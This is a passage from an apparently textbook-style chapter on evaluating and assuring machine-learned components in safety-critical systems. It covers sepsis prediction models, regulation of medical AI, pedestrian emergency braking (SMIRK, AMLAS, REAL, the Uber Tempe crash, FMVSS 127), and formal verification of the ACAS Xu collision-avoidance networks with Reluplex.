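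Epic's model did worse at early prediction partly because it had less information earlier in the stay. A typical sepsis patient had 22 recorded orders when treatment began and 79 by the time the criteria were met. To separate this effect from that of copying doctors' decisions, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores and patient history but no doctors' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, so early prediction was difficult even without copying, but the AUC of Epic's model fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47.

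The formal criteria are also a doubtful target. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics seven hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, a widely used definition of sepsis. A model that perfectly predicted when a patient would meet Sepsis-3, but only a few hours ahead, would still be too late for these clinicians. The usual way of applying the definition to medical records also requires a culture and antibiotics, so it leaves out patients whose sepsis was never treated.

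### The second version

Epic released a new model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past data. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The new model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original on the same patients. The original scored higher than in the 2021 study, but the two studies are not directly comparable, since many of the encounters in the 2026 study were short emergency visits by people at low risk, who are easy to rank below the seriously ill.

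The timing problem is much smaller in the new version. When the researchers counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the AUC fell by one to three points, to between 0.80 and 0.90. When the model was right, its warnings typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the clinicians acted, depending on the site.

False alarms remain common. When Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each site to catch 60% of cases, precision was between 13% and 26%. The score needed for this ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's threshold could get very different results. The model also gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour until the results of a routine blood count arrive, and the study excluded patients who developed sepsis before then, who made up 30% of all cases at Michigan. If the alert catches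 60% of the remaining 70%, it could catch only about 42% of the hospital's sepsis cases in time.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found another way a good evaluation result can be misleading. They ran the second version at three hospitals near Boston without showing its alerts to staff, so the alerts could not influence treatment. They first used the common method, which gives each stay one score. For patients with sepsis, this was the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else it was the highest in the whole stay. The AUC was 0.86, with about six false alerts for every true one.

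This method does not count a false alarm on Monday if the patient develops sepsis on Thursday, but the nurse still has to answer it. The researchers therefore went through each stay hour by hour, took the latest scores and checked whether sepsis began in the following eight hours. The average AUC was now 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. They also simulated silencing the alert for eight hours after each alarm, as many hospitals do to reduce interruptions. An early false alarm could then silence the system as the patient was becoming ill, and the AUC fell to 0.53.

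These hospitals had not adjusted the model to their own patients, which probably lowered its performance. At four health systems that had adjusted it, Wong and colleagues found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 when they judged each prediction by whether sepsis began within 12 hours. Even there, staff would have had to respond to between 21 and 35 alerts for each case of sepsis.

Neither study measured whether patients did better. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier research in which the original model did not speed up antibiotics. But in a randomised trial in an emergency department, Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022) found that patients received antibiotics sooner with an early-warning system that alerted pharmacists as well as doctors. How a hospital organises its response to an alert may matter as much as the model's accuracy.

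### Purpose in law

American law regulates medical software according to what its maker intends it to do. The maker must show that the product is safe and effective for this intended use, which therefore determines whom to enrol in a trial and what to measure. The IDx-DR trial enrolled adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, the same group that the authorisation covers. The trial's results are not evidence about teenagers or glaucoma, and the company cannot advertise the product for either without further review.

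The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions from these rules, provided that the clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation. The Michigan researchers blamed "loose federal regulations" and the ease of adding a model to existing records software for the spread of sepsis alerts that nobody had independently tested.

Authorisation also complicates retraining a learned component, because retraining changes the product that the regulator reviewed. Since December 2022, section 515C of the same Act has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the product. In its guidance, the FDA asks the maker to describe each planned change, set out the methods for developing and testing it, and assess its benefits and risks. The maker can then carry out the plan without a new application. For an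 eye detector, a plan might allow retraining for a second type of camera if the new version matches the old one's sensitivity on a fixed set of test images. For a sepsis model, it might specify the test that each hospital's adjusted version must pass before the alerts go live. The plan must keep the product within its intended use, so it could not turn a retinopathy detector into one for glaucoma.

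The EU's AI Act uses a similar concept, the "intended purpose", which is the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as stated in the instructions, technical documentation and sales material. For high-risk systems, Article 9 requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit this purpose, which is close to what the IDx-DR team did. Article 72 requires the provider to have a plan for collecting and analysing performance data for as long as the system is in use. Such a plan could use quarterly samples like those from India. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider set out at the first assessment do not require a new assessment.

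The high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as the triage of emergency patients, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The EU's Medical Device Regulation already requires makers of medical devices to monitor their products after sale.

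These rules can only be as demanding as the purpose the developer declares. *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* noted in 2020 that approval in the United States and Europe depended mainly on accuracy and did not explicitly require better outcomes for patients. If Epic declares that its model "predicts sepsis", an AUC calculated from every prediction up to discharge might look like adequate evidence, and the original model scored 0.87 by that standard. But Epic told Jercich that the purpose was to find patients whom clinicians might otherwise miss. A test of that purpose has to exclude predictions made after treatment began, and the same model scored 0.47 on that test.

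## Automatic braking for pedestrians: dividing a safety goal between a learned detector and the rest of the vehicle

Unlike a sepsis alert, which leaves the next step to a nurse or doctor, an automatic emergency brake acts within a second or two without human approval. It can kill by missing a pedestrian or by stopping hard for no reason in front of other traffic. The safety goal is that the car must not hit people, and no single component can achieve it. Radar measures an object's distance and approach speed, ordinary code works out when to brake, and the brakes slow the car. The learned component tells from a camera image whether the object is a person, which is the one task nobody can write rules for. Before training it, engineers have to decide how much of the safety goal depends on that answer and express that as a number.

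### From the safety goal to a miss rate

A car travelling at speed v, with a delay t before the brakes act and a deceleration a, needs this distance to stop:

d = vt + v² / 2a

At 60 km/h (16.7 m/s), with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 7 m/s², the car travels 8.3 m during the delay and 19.8 m while braking, so it needs about 28 m to stop. This figure depends on a domain assumption about grip. On a slippery road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 43 m.

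The detector has to recognise the pedestrian before the car is 28 m away, and it needs a few images to do so. If the camera takes 10 images a second, the car travels 1.7 m between images. If the team also requires the detector to work from 40 m, it gets at least seven images before the car reaches the last point at which it can stop. A single detection may be a mistake, so the controller waits for three before it brakes. The system therefore fails if the detector misses the pedestrian in five or more of the seven images.

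Let p be the share of images in which the detector misses a pedestrian. If a miss in one image makes a miss in the next no more likely, then

P(failure) = 21p⁵(1 − p)² + 7p⁶(1 − p) + p⁷

A team that tolerates one failure in 10,000 encounters could accept a miss rate of almost 9% per image. At 7%, the system would fail in about 3 of every 100,000 encounters.

In practice, misses are correlated from one image to the next. A detector that misses a child in a dark coat will probably miss the same child a tenth of a second later, because little in the picture has changed. Suppose the detector never recognises 2% of pedestrians and misses the others in 5.1% of images. The overall miss rate is still 7%, but the system fails for at least one pedestrian in 50, more than 600 times as often as the formula predicts.

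The requirement should therefore apply to whole encounters, or at least sequences of images. Testing it takes many different pedestrians, and a million images of the same 50 people would not be enough. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one encounter in 10,000 ends in failure, a team would need about 30,000 encounters without a failure.

### SMIRK and its operational design domain

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) fully divided a safety goal between a learned detector and the rest of the vehicle, and they published the code, data and safety documents. SMIRK is a pedestrian braking system that runs in a driving simulator. When its radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, SMIRK sends the latest camera image to the detector, a standard neural network called YOLOv5 that draws a box around any pedestrian it finds. A second network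 then checks that the image resembles the training data, and a few hand-written rules reject impossible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the detection passes both checks, the car brakes at full power.

An operational design domain is the stated conditions in which a system's makers intend it to work. SMIRK's covers a single-lane asphalt road with clear markings, running through green fields on a clear day with the sun overhead. The car travels at no more than 70 km/h and there is no other traffic. At most one pedestrian appears, upright, either standing still or moving in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h. Borg and colleagues chose these ideal conditions so that they could complete the safety case, which still needed 34 pieces of documentation.

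At 70 km/h, the car covers 78 m in four seconds and, by the formula above, needs about 37 m to stop. SMIRK's requirements for the detector apply within 80 m, with a separate limit on misses within 50 m.

The top-level requirement is that SMIRK brakes "if and only if" the car is about to hit a pedestrian. The "if" addresses the hazard of missing a pedestrian, who would probably die if hit, though the driver still has a chance to brake. The "only if" addresses "ghost braking", for example for a traffic cone, which is somewhat less severe but which the driver can do nothing to counteract. A car that braked for every object would meet the "if" half of the requirement, so the team wrote separate requirements for the two hazards.

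### Data requirements and a guard against unfamiliar inputs

The requirements for the detector lead to requirements for its data, which Borg and colleagues sort under four headings:

- Relevant: each image shows a road in the design domain, as the car's own camera would see it.
- Complete: pedestrians appear from every angle and at distances from 10 to 100 m, sometimes partly out of view.
- Balanced: the data represent both sexes and different ages.
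- Accurate: each label is a box that contains the whole pedestrian and is at most 10% too large in any dimension.

Scripts generated 4,928 scenes with eight human figures and 100 scenes with simple shapes such as cones and spheres. The team then divided the data by figure, so that the detector would be tested on figures that were not in the training images. This makes the test harder, but it also means that only the collection as a whole is balanced, and the training images show two men, one woman and no children.

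The network that guards against unfamiliar inputs is an autoencoder. It compresses the part of the image inside the detector's box to about a thirtieth of its size and then tries to reconstruct the original. Because it learned to do this on the training images, it should reconstruct a familiar kind of pedestrian well and a cone badly. SMIRK rejects the detection if

average of (x − x′)² over all pixels > 0.004

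where x is a pixel's original value and x′ the reconstructed one. The team first tried using the whole image, but the background swamped the object. The guard also proved unreliable at close range, so SMIRK ignores it within 10 m. Beyond that distance, once the guard has rejected an object, SMIRK treats it as an anomaly for the rest of the encounter.

### What the tests found

A separate company tested the component on about 209,000 images not used in its development. The images showed a woman in business clothes, a child, a construction worker and two simple shapes.

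| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% or 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector met the limit on false detections only with the guard, which rejected every simple shape. But the guard added 2,762 misses, all within 50 m, where misses matter most, and 2,546 of them were images of the construction worker. Nobody in the training images wore work clothes, so the guard probably flagged him as unfamiliar. SMIRK does not brake when the guard flags a detection, which prevents ghost braking but makes it less likely to brake for people who look different from those in the training data.

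The last row has two limits because the paper is inconsistent. In its list of requirements, 99% of sequences must contain no more than one miss, but the limit in its results is 97%. The complete component reached 97.7%, so it meets only the 97% limit.

That row also shows that misses tend to persist within a sequence. Without the guard, the detector missed 0.14% of pedestrian images within 80 m. If those misses had been independent, about 2 sequences in 100,000 would have contained two or more. About 132 in 100,000 did, roughly 70 times as many.

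Some of the detections counted as false were of real people. The team counted a detection as correct only if the detector's box and the true box overlapped by at least half of their combined area. A box around only the upper body of a distant child could fail this test, even though the car should brake for the child. Engineers therefore have to test the whole car as well as score the detector on single images.

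The team ran 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians and 13 with simple shapes, then repeated them with small random changes. SMIRK braked for every pedestrian and for none of the shapes. It avoided a collision in 23 of the original 25 pedestrian encounters. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 m from the car, and the car hit one of them at almost full speed. No detector can prevent every collision of this kind, so the goal "the car must not hit people" has to become something like "the car must not hit people who were visible beyond its stopping distance, and must slow down as much as it can for the rest".

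### Building a safety case with AMLAS

A safety case is a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a six-stage method for the part of a safety case that covers a learned component. SMIRK went through all six stages.

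1. The team takes the safety requirements for the whole vehicle and decides what the learned component must contribute. In the guidance's example, the component must identify people on or near a crossing, in their correct position, when the car is 50 m away. If radar or a driver provides a backup, the component may carry less of the burden.
2. The team translates this into something measurable for the model, such as how closely the boxes must fit, and has others review the result. At SMIRK, engineers from the partner organisations inspected the requirements document line by line.
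3. The team derives the data requirements and produces three separate datasets, one for development, one for the developers' own tests and one for independent verification.
4. The developers train the model and check it against the requirements on their own test data.
5. People who did not build the model test it on the verification data.
6. The team installs the model in the full system, tests it in realistic scenarios and keeps a log of the errors to expect. SMIRK's log records that the detector struggles with distant children and with people partly out of view.

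A failure at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one. Each stage ends with a written argument that links the evidence to a claim, so a reviewer can trace a claim such as "the detector works for people of all sizes" to the data requirement behind it and the test that supports it. Readers can see the inconsistent limit on sequences of images only because SMIRK's developers published this documentation.

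AMLAS assumes that the requirements for the whole vehicle are already correct, which a separate safety process must show. Under the AMLAS guidance, those requirements should state how much risk is acceptable, but SMIRK's 93% comes from an example in that guidance. Borg and colleagues confirmed that the figure worked in their simulator, but did not derive it from a tolerable number of collisions. The system tests can't supply that number either. Fifty successful runs would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6% even if they were a random sample of encounters, and the team chose these scenarios to cover particular combinations of conditions.

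The evidence also comes entirely from a simulator, which contains only what its scripts put there. SMIRK's detector has had to reject only five simple shapes, whereas a real road has dogs, prams, posters of people and plastic bags. The simulated pedestrians also all share one radar signature. Borg and colleagues acknowledge these limits and warn against using SMIRK in a real vehicle.

### Finding obstacles to a goal

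AMLAS begins with vehicle requirements that someone else has approved. REAL, a framework Bennaceur and colleagues published in June 2026, uses failures to check whether the requirements and assumptions are wrong. It starts with a goal model, a diagram that splits a goal into smaller goals and assigns each to a component. The goal "Pedestrians can cross safely" depends on the detector always detecting the pedestrian and on the controller braking in response. The diagram also records domain assumptions, such as that the pedestrian is visible.

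An obstacle is a condition that prevents a goal from being achieved. In terms of the relation D, S ⊨ R, let D(θ) be the domain with particular settings θ for weather, clothing and so on. A condition O is an obstacle if

D(θ), S ⊨ O and O ⇒ ¬R

O arises under those settings with the system as built, and the requirement fails whenever O holds. An example of O is "the pedestrian looks too small in the image."

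To find obstacles, REAL generates scenes from a grammar that combines an actor, an environment and a behaviour, such as a child crossing from the left in fog. An evolutionary search favours scenes that lead to a collision, late braking or needless braking. Engineers then set aside failures in scenes outside the system's intended conditions and group the rest into obstacles.

Bennaceur and colleagues tried this in the CARLA driving simulator, with a small version of YOLOv5 trained on ordinary photographs. In 25 initial runs, detection was unreliable for both adults and children. Further experiments changed one or two factors at a time. The detector consistently failed to recognise children with enough confidence to trigger the brakes. With 15 runs for each combination of distance and direction, failures also occurred at short distances, even with adults. When the team varied the clothing,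 again with 15 runs each, the car stopped late at least once for an adult in bright clothes. In moderate fog, with five runs for each type of pedestrian, the detector missed the children every time. The team identified small size, poor contrast with the background and poor visibility as obstacles.

It then tried repairs to different parts of the system.

| What changed | Repair | Result |
|---|---|---|
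| Model | A larger version of YOLOv5 | Average precision rose from 0.47 to 0.55, but braking was still late at short distances |
| Data | Further training on 1,000 labelled examples of children | Collisions in the scenes that had failed fell from 100% to 0% in clear weather; successful braking in fog rose from 0% to 100% |
| Data | Further training on 50 labelled failures | Confidence rose by less than 5%, and failures with children and fog remained |
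| Control logic | Gentle braking from 30% confidence, full braking above 85% | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8% (2 of 25 runs) |
| Requirements | Explicit limits on visibility, delay and confidence, with weaker guarantees when the detector is unsure | Clearer claims, but no measured effect on safety |

The change to the control logic prevented most collisions without any change to the detector, which had already been producing useful but uncertain evidence that the original controller did not use. A threshold of 30% would probably increase needless braking, but the paper gives no figure for needless braking after this repair.

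The larger model's slower response probably does not explain the late braking, although Bennaceur and colleagues blame it. Response time rose from 5.6 to 7.2 milliseconds per image, and a car at 60 km/h travels less than 3 cm in the extra time.

The samples are also small. With 2 collisions in 25 runs, the true collision rate could be between about 1% and 26%. Five successes in five foggy runs would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%. The 1,000 examples of children came from a dataset made with the same simulator, so some of the improvement may come from fitting the detector to CARLA's graphics. No real stakeholders took part, and the study did not compare REAL with another method. The study shows that REAL can connect a failure to a choice of repair, but it provides little evidence about how well any repair would work on a road.

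Engineers can repair the requirements without making pedestrians safer. If they add "visibility is at least 100 m" to the design domain, a collision in fog no longer violates the requirements. The change makes pedestrians safer only if the car can recognise fog and then slow down or hand over to the driver.

### A missing requirement in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo driving itself at about 72 km/h, with an employee in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs what the software did.

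| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | An unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | A vehicle or an unknown object, alternately | Nowhere, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | A bicycle | Nowhere, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | An unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
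| 1.2 | A bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected her 107 m away, and by the earlier formula the car needed about 39 m to stop. The system tracked her from then until the crash but failed to predict where she would go, so a limit on missed objects would not have exposed the fault.

Two design decisions caused this. The software predicted movement partly from an object's assumed goal, such as following a lane, and the NTSB found that its design did not consider people who cross outside a crosswalk. The software also discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it reclassified the object, so it several times treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object with no history.

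The software's design left out jaywalking, though the company had reason to know that it happens. Its training course taught operators to look out for jaywalkers, and operators told the NTSB that they met them routinely.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but, by design, held off braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it was worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. During that second, the software was supposed to check the hazard while the operator took over, but it gave the operator no warning. The design also ruled out maximum braking if that could not prevent the collision entirely. After the delay, the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 63 km/h.

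The speeds and times in the report allow a rough estimate of the delay's effect. Braking at 7 m/s² from the moment the software recognised the emergency would have reduced the speed at impact to about 28 km/h. But another setting, meant to keep the ride smooth, limited how quickly braking could build up. Within that limit, the car would still have been travelling at about 56 km/h at impact, so removing the delay alone would have reduced the impact speed only a little.

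Preventing the crash then depended on the operator, who was the main safeguard in the design. Her phone was streaming a television programme, and she had spent about a third of the drive looking down. The NTSB gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber's poor assessment of risk, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against the inattention that automation tends to cause. SMIRK's hazard analysis relies on a similar assumption, that the driver can brake for a missed pedestrian. Under AMLAS, engineers who assign part of a safety goal to a human should account for people's tendency to over-rely on automation.

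Volvo's own emergency brake might have helped, but Uber's system switched it off because the two radars interfered with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path, assuming perfect sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the speed to below 16 km/h in the others.

After the crash, Uber let its software assign pedestrians the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk and keep each object's history when its label changed. It also removed the one-second delay, allowed braking to build up four times as fast, and resolved the conflict with Volvo's braking system, which it then left on. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. The company reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more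 than 40 km/h on a one-mile loop, so the result is weak evidence about false alarms at the speed of the crash.

### Braking rules and standards in late 2026

American law does not yet require new cars to brake automatically for pedestrians, but a rule that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) adopted in May 2024, FMVSS 127, will require it for cars and light trucks. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), a car must detect pedestrians in daylight and in darkness and brake for them automatically at speeds up to 45 mph (72 km/h), about the speed of the car in Tempe. It must also brake for other vehicles at up to 90 mph, and avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph. NHTSA expects the rule to save at least 360 lives a year.

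The deadline for most manufacturers is 1 September 2029. An industry group challenged the rule in court in January 2025, and the case is on hold. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to 1 September 2031, but the 2029 deadline stands until the agency adopts the change. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quotes the agency's head as saying that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary, and puzzling when the government is speeding up approval of driverless cars that rely on the same kind of braking.

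The rule sets requirements for the whole car and leaves the manufacturer to divide them among components. It tests them in defined scenarios, which can contain errors. In November 2024, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (Federal Register, 2024) corrected an error in the test for a pedestrian who steps out from behind an obstruction. A car can pass every such test and still fail to detect people who look unlike the test dummies, so the manufacturer needs other evidence about the detector.

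Three international standards deal with that evidence. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions. It would not have been enough in Tempe, where the system reported no faults in its sensors or software. ISO 21448, which became a full standard in 2022, covers hazards that arise even when everything works as designed, for example because a detector is too weak or a requirement is missing. Developers who follow it test the dangerous situations they know about, search for ones they don't, and show that the remaining risk is acceptably small.

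The third, ISO/PAS 8800, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles. ISO published it in December 2024 as a "publicly available specification", a provisional document that ISO must confirm, convert or withdraw after a few years. Borg and colleagues, writing while ISO 21448 and the AI standard were both still in preparation, noted that such standards specify what a safety case must contain, but that each company must gather the evidence and argue that it is sufficient. Each company therefore still has to choose and justify its own limit on how many pedestrians a detector may miss.

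## An aircraft collision-avoidance network: what a formal specification can and cannot secure

A collision-avoidance system for aircraft can work from seven numbers, so engineers can specify exactly what it should output over a whole range of inputs and try to prove that a network meets the specification. A pedestrian detector, by contrast, takes in a whole camera image, and nobody can state in equations which images contain a pedestrian. Researchers proved that an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft which way to turn when another aircraft comes near, met many such specifications, but the prototype could still steer the aircraft into a collision.

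### A table too large for the aircraft

Once a second, ACAS Xu reads these values about its own aircraft and the other one, called the intruder.

| Symbol | Input |
|---|---|
| ρ | Distance to the intruder, in feet |
| θ | Direction of the intruder, relative to the aircraft's own heading |
| ψ | Intruder's heading, relative to the aircraft's own |
| v_own, v_int | Speeds of the two aircraft, in feet per second |
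| τ | Seconds until the aircraft lose their vertical separation |
| a_prev | Previous advisory |

It then issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), or a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second).

The original design used a lookup table rather than machine learning. A computer calculated in advance how good each advisory would be at every point on a grid of situations, and stored the scores in the table. In flight, the system looked up the nearest grid point and chose the advisory with the best score. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, explain that the table was too large to be practical. The full version took up hundreds of gigabytes. Removing grid points where the scores varied smoothly shrank it by a factor of 180, but that left 120 million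 points with five scores each, or over 2 GB. Existing aircraft computers could hold perhaps 120 MB, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive.

The engineers therefore already had a working solution and needed only a smaller copy of it, which is an unusual reason to use machine learning. They tried decision trees first, but trees of up to 100 MB gave a different advisory from the table at more than 6% of grid points. A single neural network with about 600,000 parameters took up only 2.4 MB and differed from the table at 2%.

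That network took 50 times as long as a table lookup, too slow for a system that may have to handle 30 intruders within one second. The team replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of the five previous advisories and nine values of τ. Each had six hidden layers of 45 units (50 in the version that researchers later verified). Because only one network runs for each situation, the set was slightly faster than the table. It also used about a thousandth of the memory.

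### Costs first, then scores

The designers had already turned the system's purpose into numbers when they made the table. They described an encounter as a Markov decision process, a model in which each action leads to the next situation with known probabilities. They assigned costs to collisions and to disruptive alerts, and the computer worked out the scores with dynamic programming, which in its standard form solves

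Q(s, a) = −c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′)

Here Q(s, a) is the score of advisory a in situation s, and c is the advisory's immediate cost. The sum averages over the situations s′ that might come next, assuming the system picks the best advisory a′ from then on.

Suppose the designers assign a penalty of 10,000 to a collision and 1 to an alert. The table will recommend an alert whenever it lowers the chance of a collision by more than 1 in 10,000. If the designers raise the penalty for an alert to 5, the system will interrupt fewer flights, but the risk of collision will be higher. Training a network on the table cannot show which penalty is right, and a network that copied the table perfectly would also copy any mistake in the penalties.

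### Keeping the table's best advisory

The usual way to train a network to copy numbers is to minimise the average squared error. This worked poorly for ACAS Xu because the best and second-best advisories often have nearly equal scores. Say the table gives −10 to a weak left turn and −10.5 to a strong one. A network that outputs −10.4 and −10.1 is off by only 0.4 on each score, but it picks the wrong turn. With ordinary squared error, the network reproduced the table's turning advisories only 72–74% of the time.

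Training the network simply to name the best advisory would have lost the scores, which the system needs. Sensors are imprecise, so ACAS Xu averages the scores over several possible positions of the intruder before it chooses. Julian and colleagues therefore kept the squared error but made it asymmetric. If e is the network's score minus the table's, and k is a number greater than 1, the loss is

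- for the best advisory: 4k × e² if e < 0, otherwise e²
- for each other advisory: k × e² if e > 0, otherwise e²

The loss penalises both errors in the example heavily. If the errors were the same size but in the opposite directions, giving −9.6 and −10.9, the loss would be lower and the network would choose correctly. The factor of four compensates for the fact that there are four other advisories for every best one. With this loss, the network kept 90–94% of the turning advisories.

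ACAS Xu's designers fine-tune the system by adjusting scores in flight, for example to stop a strong alert from ending too early. Because the new asymmetric loss widened the gap between the best advisory and the next, these adjustments changed the networks' choices less than they changed the table's. The team solved this by applying the adjustments before working out which advisory the loss should favour. It also removed from the training data one penalty that made the scores jump abruptly, and had ordinary code add it back afterwards.

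Simulations of 10 million encounters showed how much these details mattered.

| Version | Near mid-air collisions per 10 million encounters | Encounters with an alert | Encounters with a reversed turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 1,472 | 67.1% | 2.7% |
| 45 networks, first attempt | 1,846 | 56.7% | 4.8% |
| With the abrupt penalty handled separately | 1,564 | 61.0% | 4.4% |
| With in-flight adjustments in training as well | 1,451 | 65.1% | 3.1% |

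The first set of networks looked like a good copy of the table but led to 25% more near-collisions than the table did. The final set performed about as well as the table. It had 21 fewer near-collisions, but that difference could be due to chance. A network could in principle do better than the table it copies, because its output changes smoothly between grid points, while the table uses the value at the nearest point.

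### Properties as inequalities

An average over simulated encounters does not rule out a bad advisory in a situation that nobody simulated. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) therefore defines ten properties that the networks should have and presents a solver, also called Reluplex, to check them. Each property requires the scores to satisfy a condition whenever the inputs lie in a given region. In these networks the lowest score marks the best advisory, and angles are in radians.

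Property 1 concerns an intruder that is far away and much slower. The score for "clear of conflict" (COC) must stay below a fixed limit:

ρ ≥ 55,947.691, v_own ≥ 1,145, v_int ≤ 60 ⇒ score(COC) ≤ 1,500

Property 3 says that the networks must not report "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching:

1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960 ⇒ score(COC) is not the lowest

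Property 8 applies to a single network, the one for a large vertical separation (τ = 100) and a previous advisory of "weak left". It should either continue the weak left turn or report that the conflict is over:

0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60,760, −π ≤ θ ≤ −0.75π, −0.1 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.1, 600 ≤ v_own ≤ 1,200, 600 ≤ v_int ≤ 1,200 ⇒ the lowest score is score(weak left) or score(COC)

### How the solver works

Each hidden unit in these networks adds up its weighted inputs to get a number b, then outputs f = max(0, b). If b is positive, the unit is active and f = b. Otherwise, it is inactive and f = 0. If engineers knew which units were active, the network would reduce to linear equations, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, could check a property quickly. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of states, far too many to try. Katz and colleagues proved that checking properties of these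 networks is NP-complete, so every known method is very slow in the worst case.

Reluplex searches for an input in the region whose output violates the property. If it finds one, engineers have a concrete counterexample. If it proves that none exists, the property holds for every input in the region, including the infinitely many that no test would cover.

A tiny network, adapted from the paper's example, shows the method. The input x lies between 0 and 1, and

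b₁ = x, f₁ = max(0, b₁)

b₂ = −x, f₂ = max(0, b₂)

y = f₁ + f₂

Suppose we ask whether y can reach 0.5. Reluplex starts with every variable at 0 and treats b and f as separate variables. It raises y to 0.5, which pushes f₁ to 0.5. This means f₁ no longer equals max(0, b₁), which Reluplex allows temporarily. It then repairs the mismatch by raising b₁ to 0.5, which sets x to 0.5 and b₂ to −0.5. All the equations now hold, so the answer is yes, reached without any guess about which units were active.

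Now suppose we ask whether y can exceed 1. Since x is never negative, the first unit always passes its input on and the second always outputs 0. So y = x, and since x is at most 1, y cannot exceed 1. The solver proved this by narrowing the range of each variable.

In a larger network, repairing one unit can break another. After five repairs to the same unit, Reluplex splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit active and one with it inactive. In the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about a tenth of the units often settled the rest. On eight simple test problems with a limit of four hours each, the best of five existing solvers solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, seven of them in under ten seconds.

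### What Reluplex proved

The ten properties were harder than the test questions.

| Property | Networks checked | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 | 110 hours |
| 2: as 1, but "clear of conflict" must not have the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 | 23 hours |
| 3 | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
| 4: as 3, for a slower intruder flying the same way | 42 | Proved for all | 3.5 hours |
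| 5, 6, 9 and 10: the right advisory in a particular region | 1 each | Proved for each | 5 to 50 hours each |
| 7: no strong turns at large vertical separation | 1 | No answer in time | – |
| 8 | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

The counterexample to property 8 exposed a real defect. The network disagreed with the table, as simulations had also suggested, and the researchers planned to retrain it. They judged the 35 failures of property 2 acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory. If that advisory was a turn, "clear of conflict" can get the worst score even when the intruder is far away. This explanation is reasonable, since frequent changes of advice are undesirable, but it also means that property 2 was wrong and that the team found this out only after the networks had failed it.

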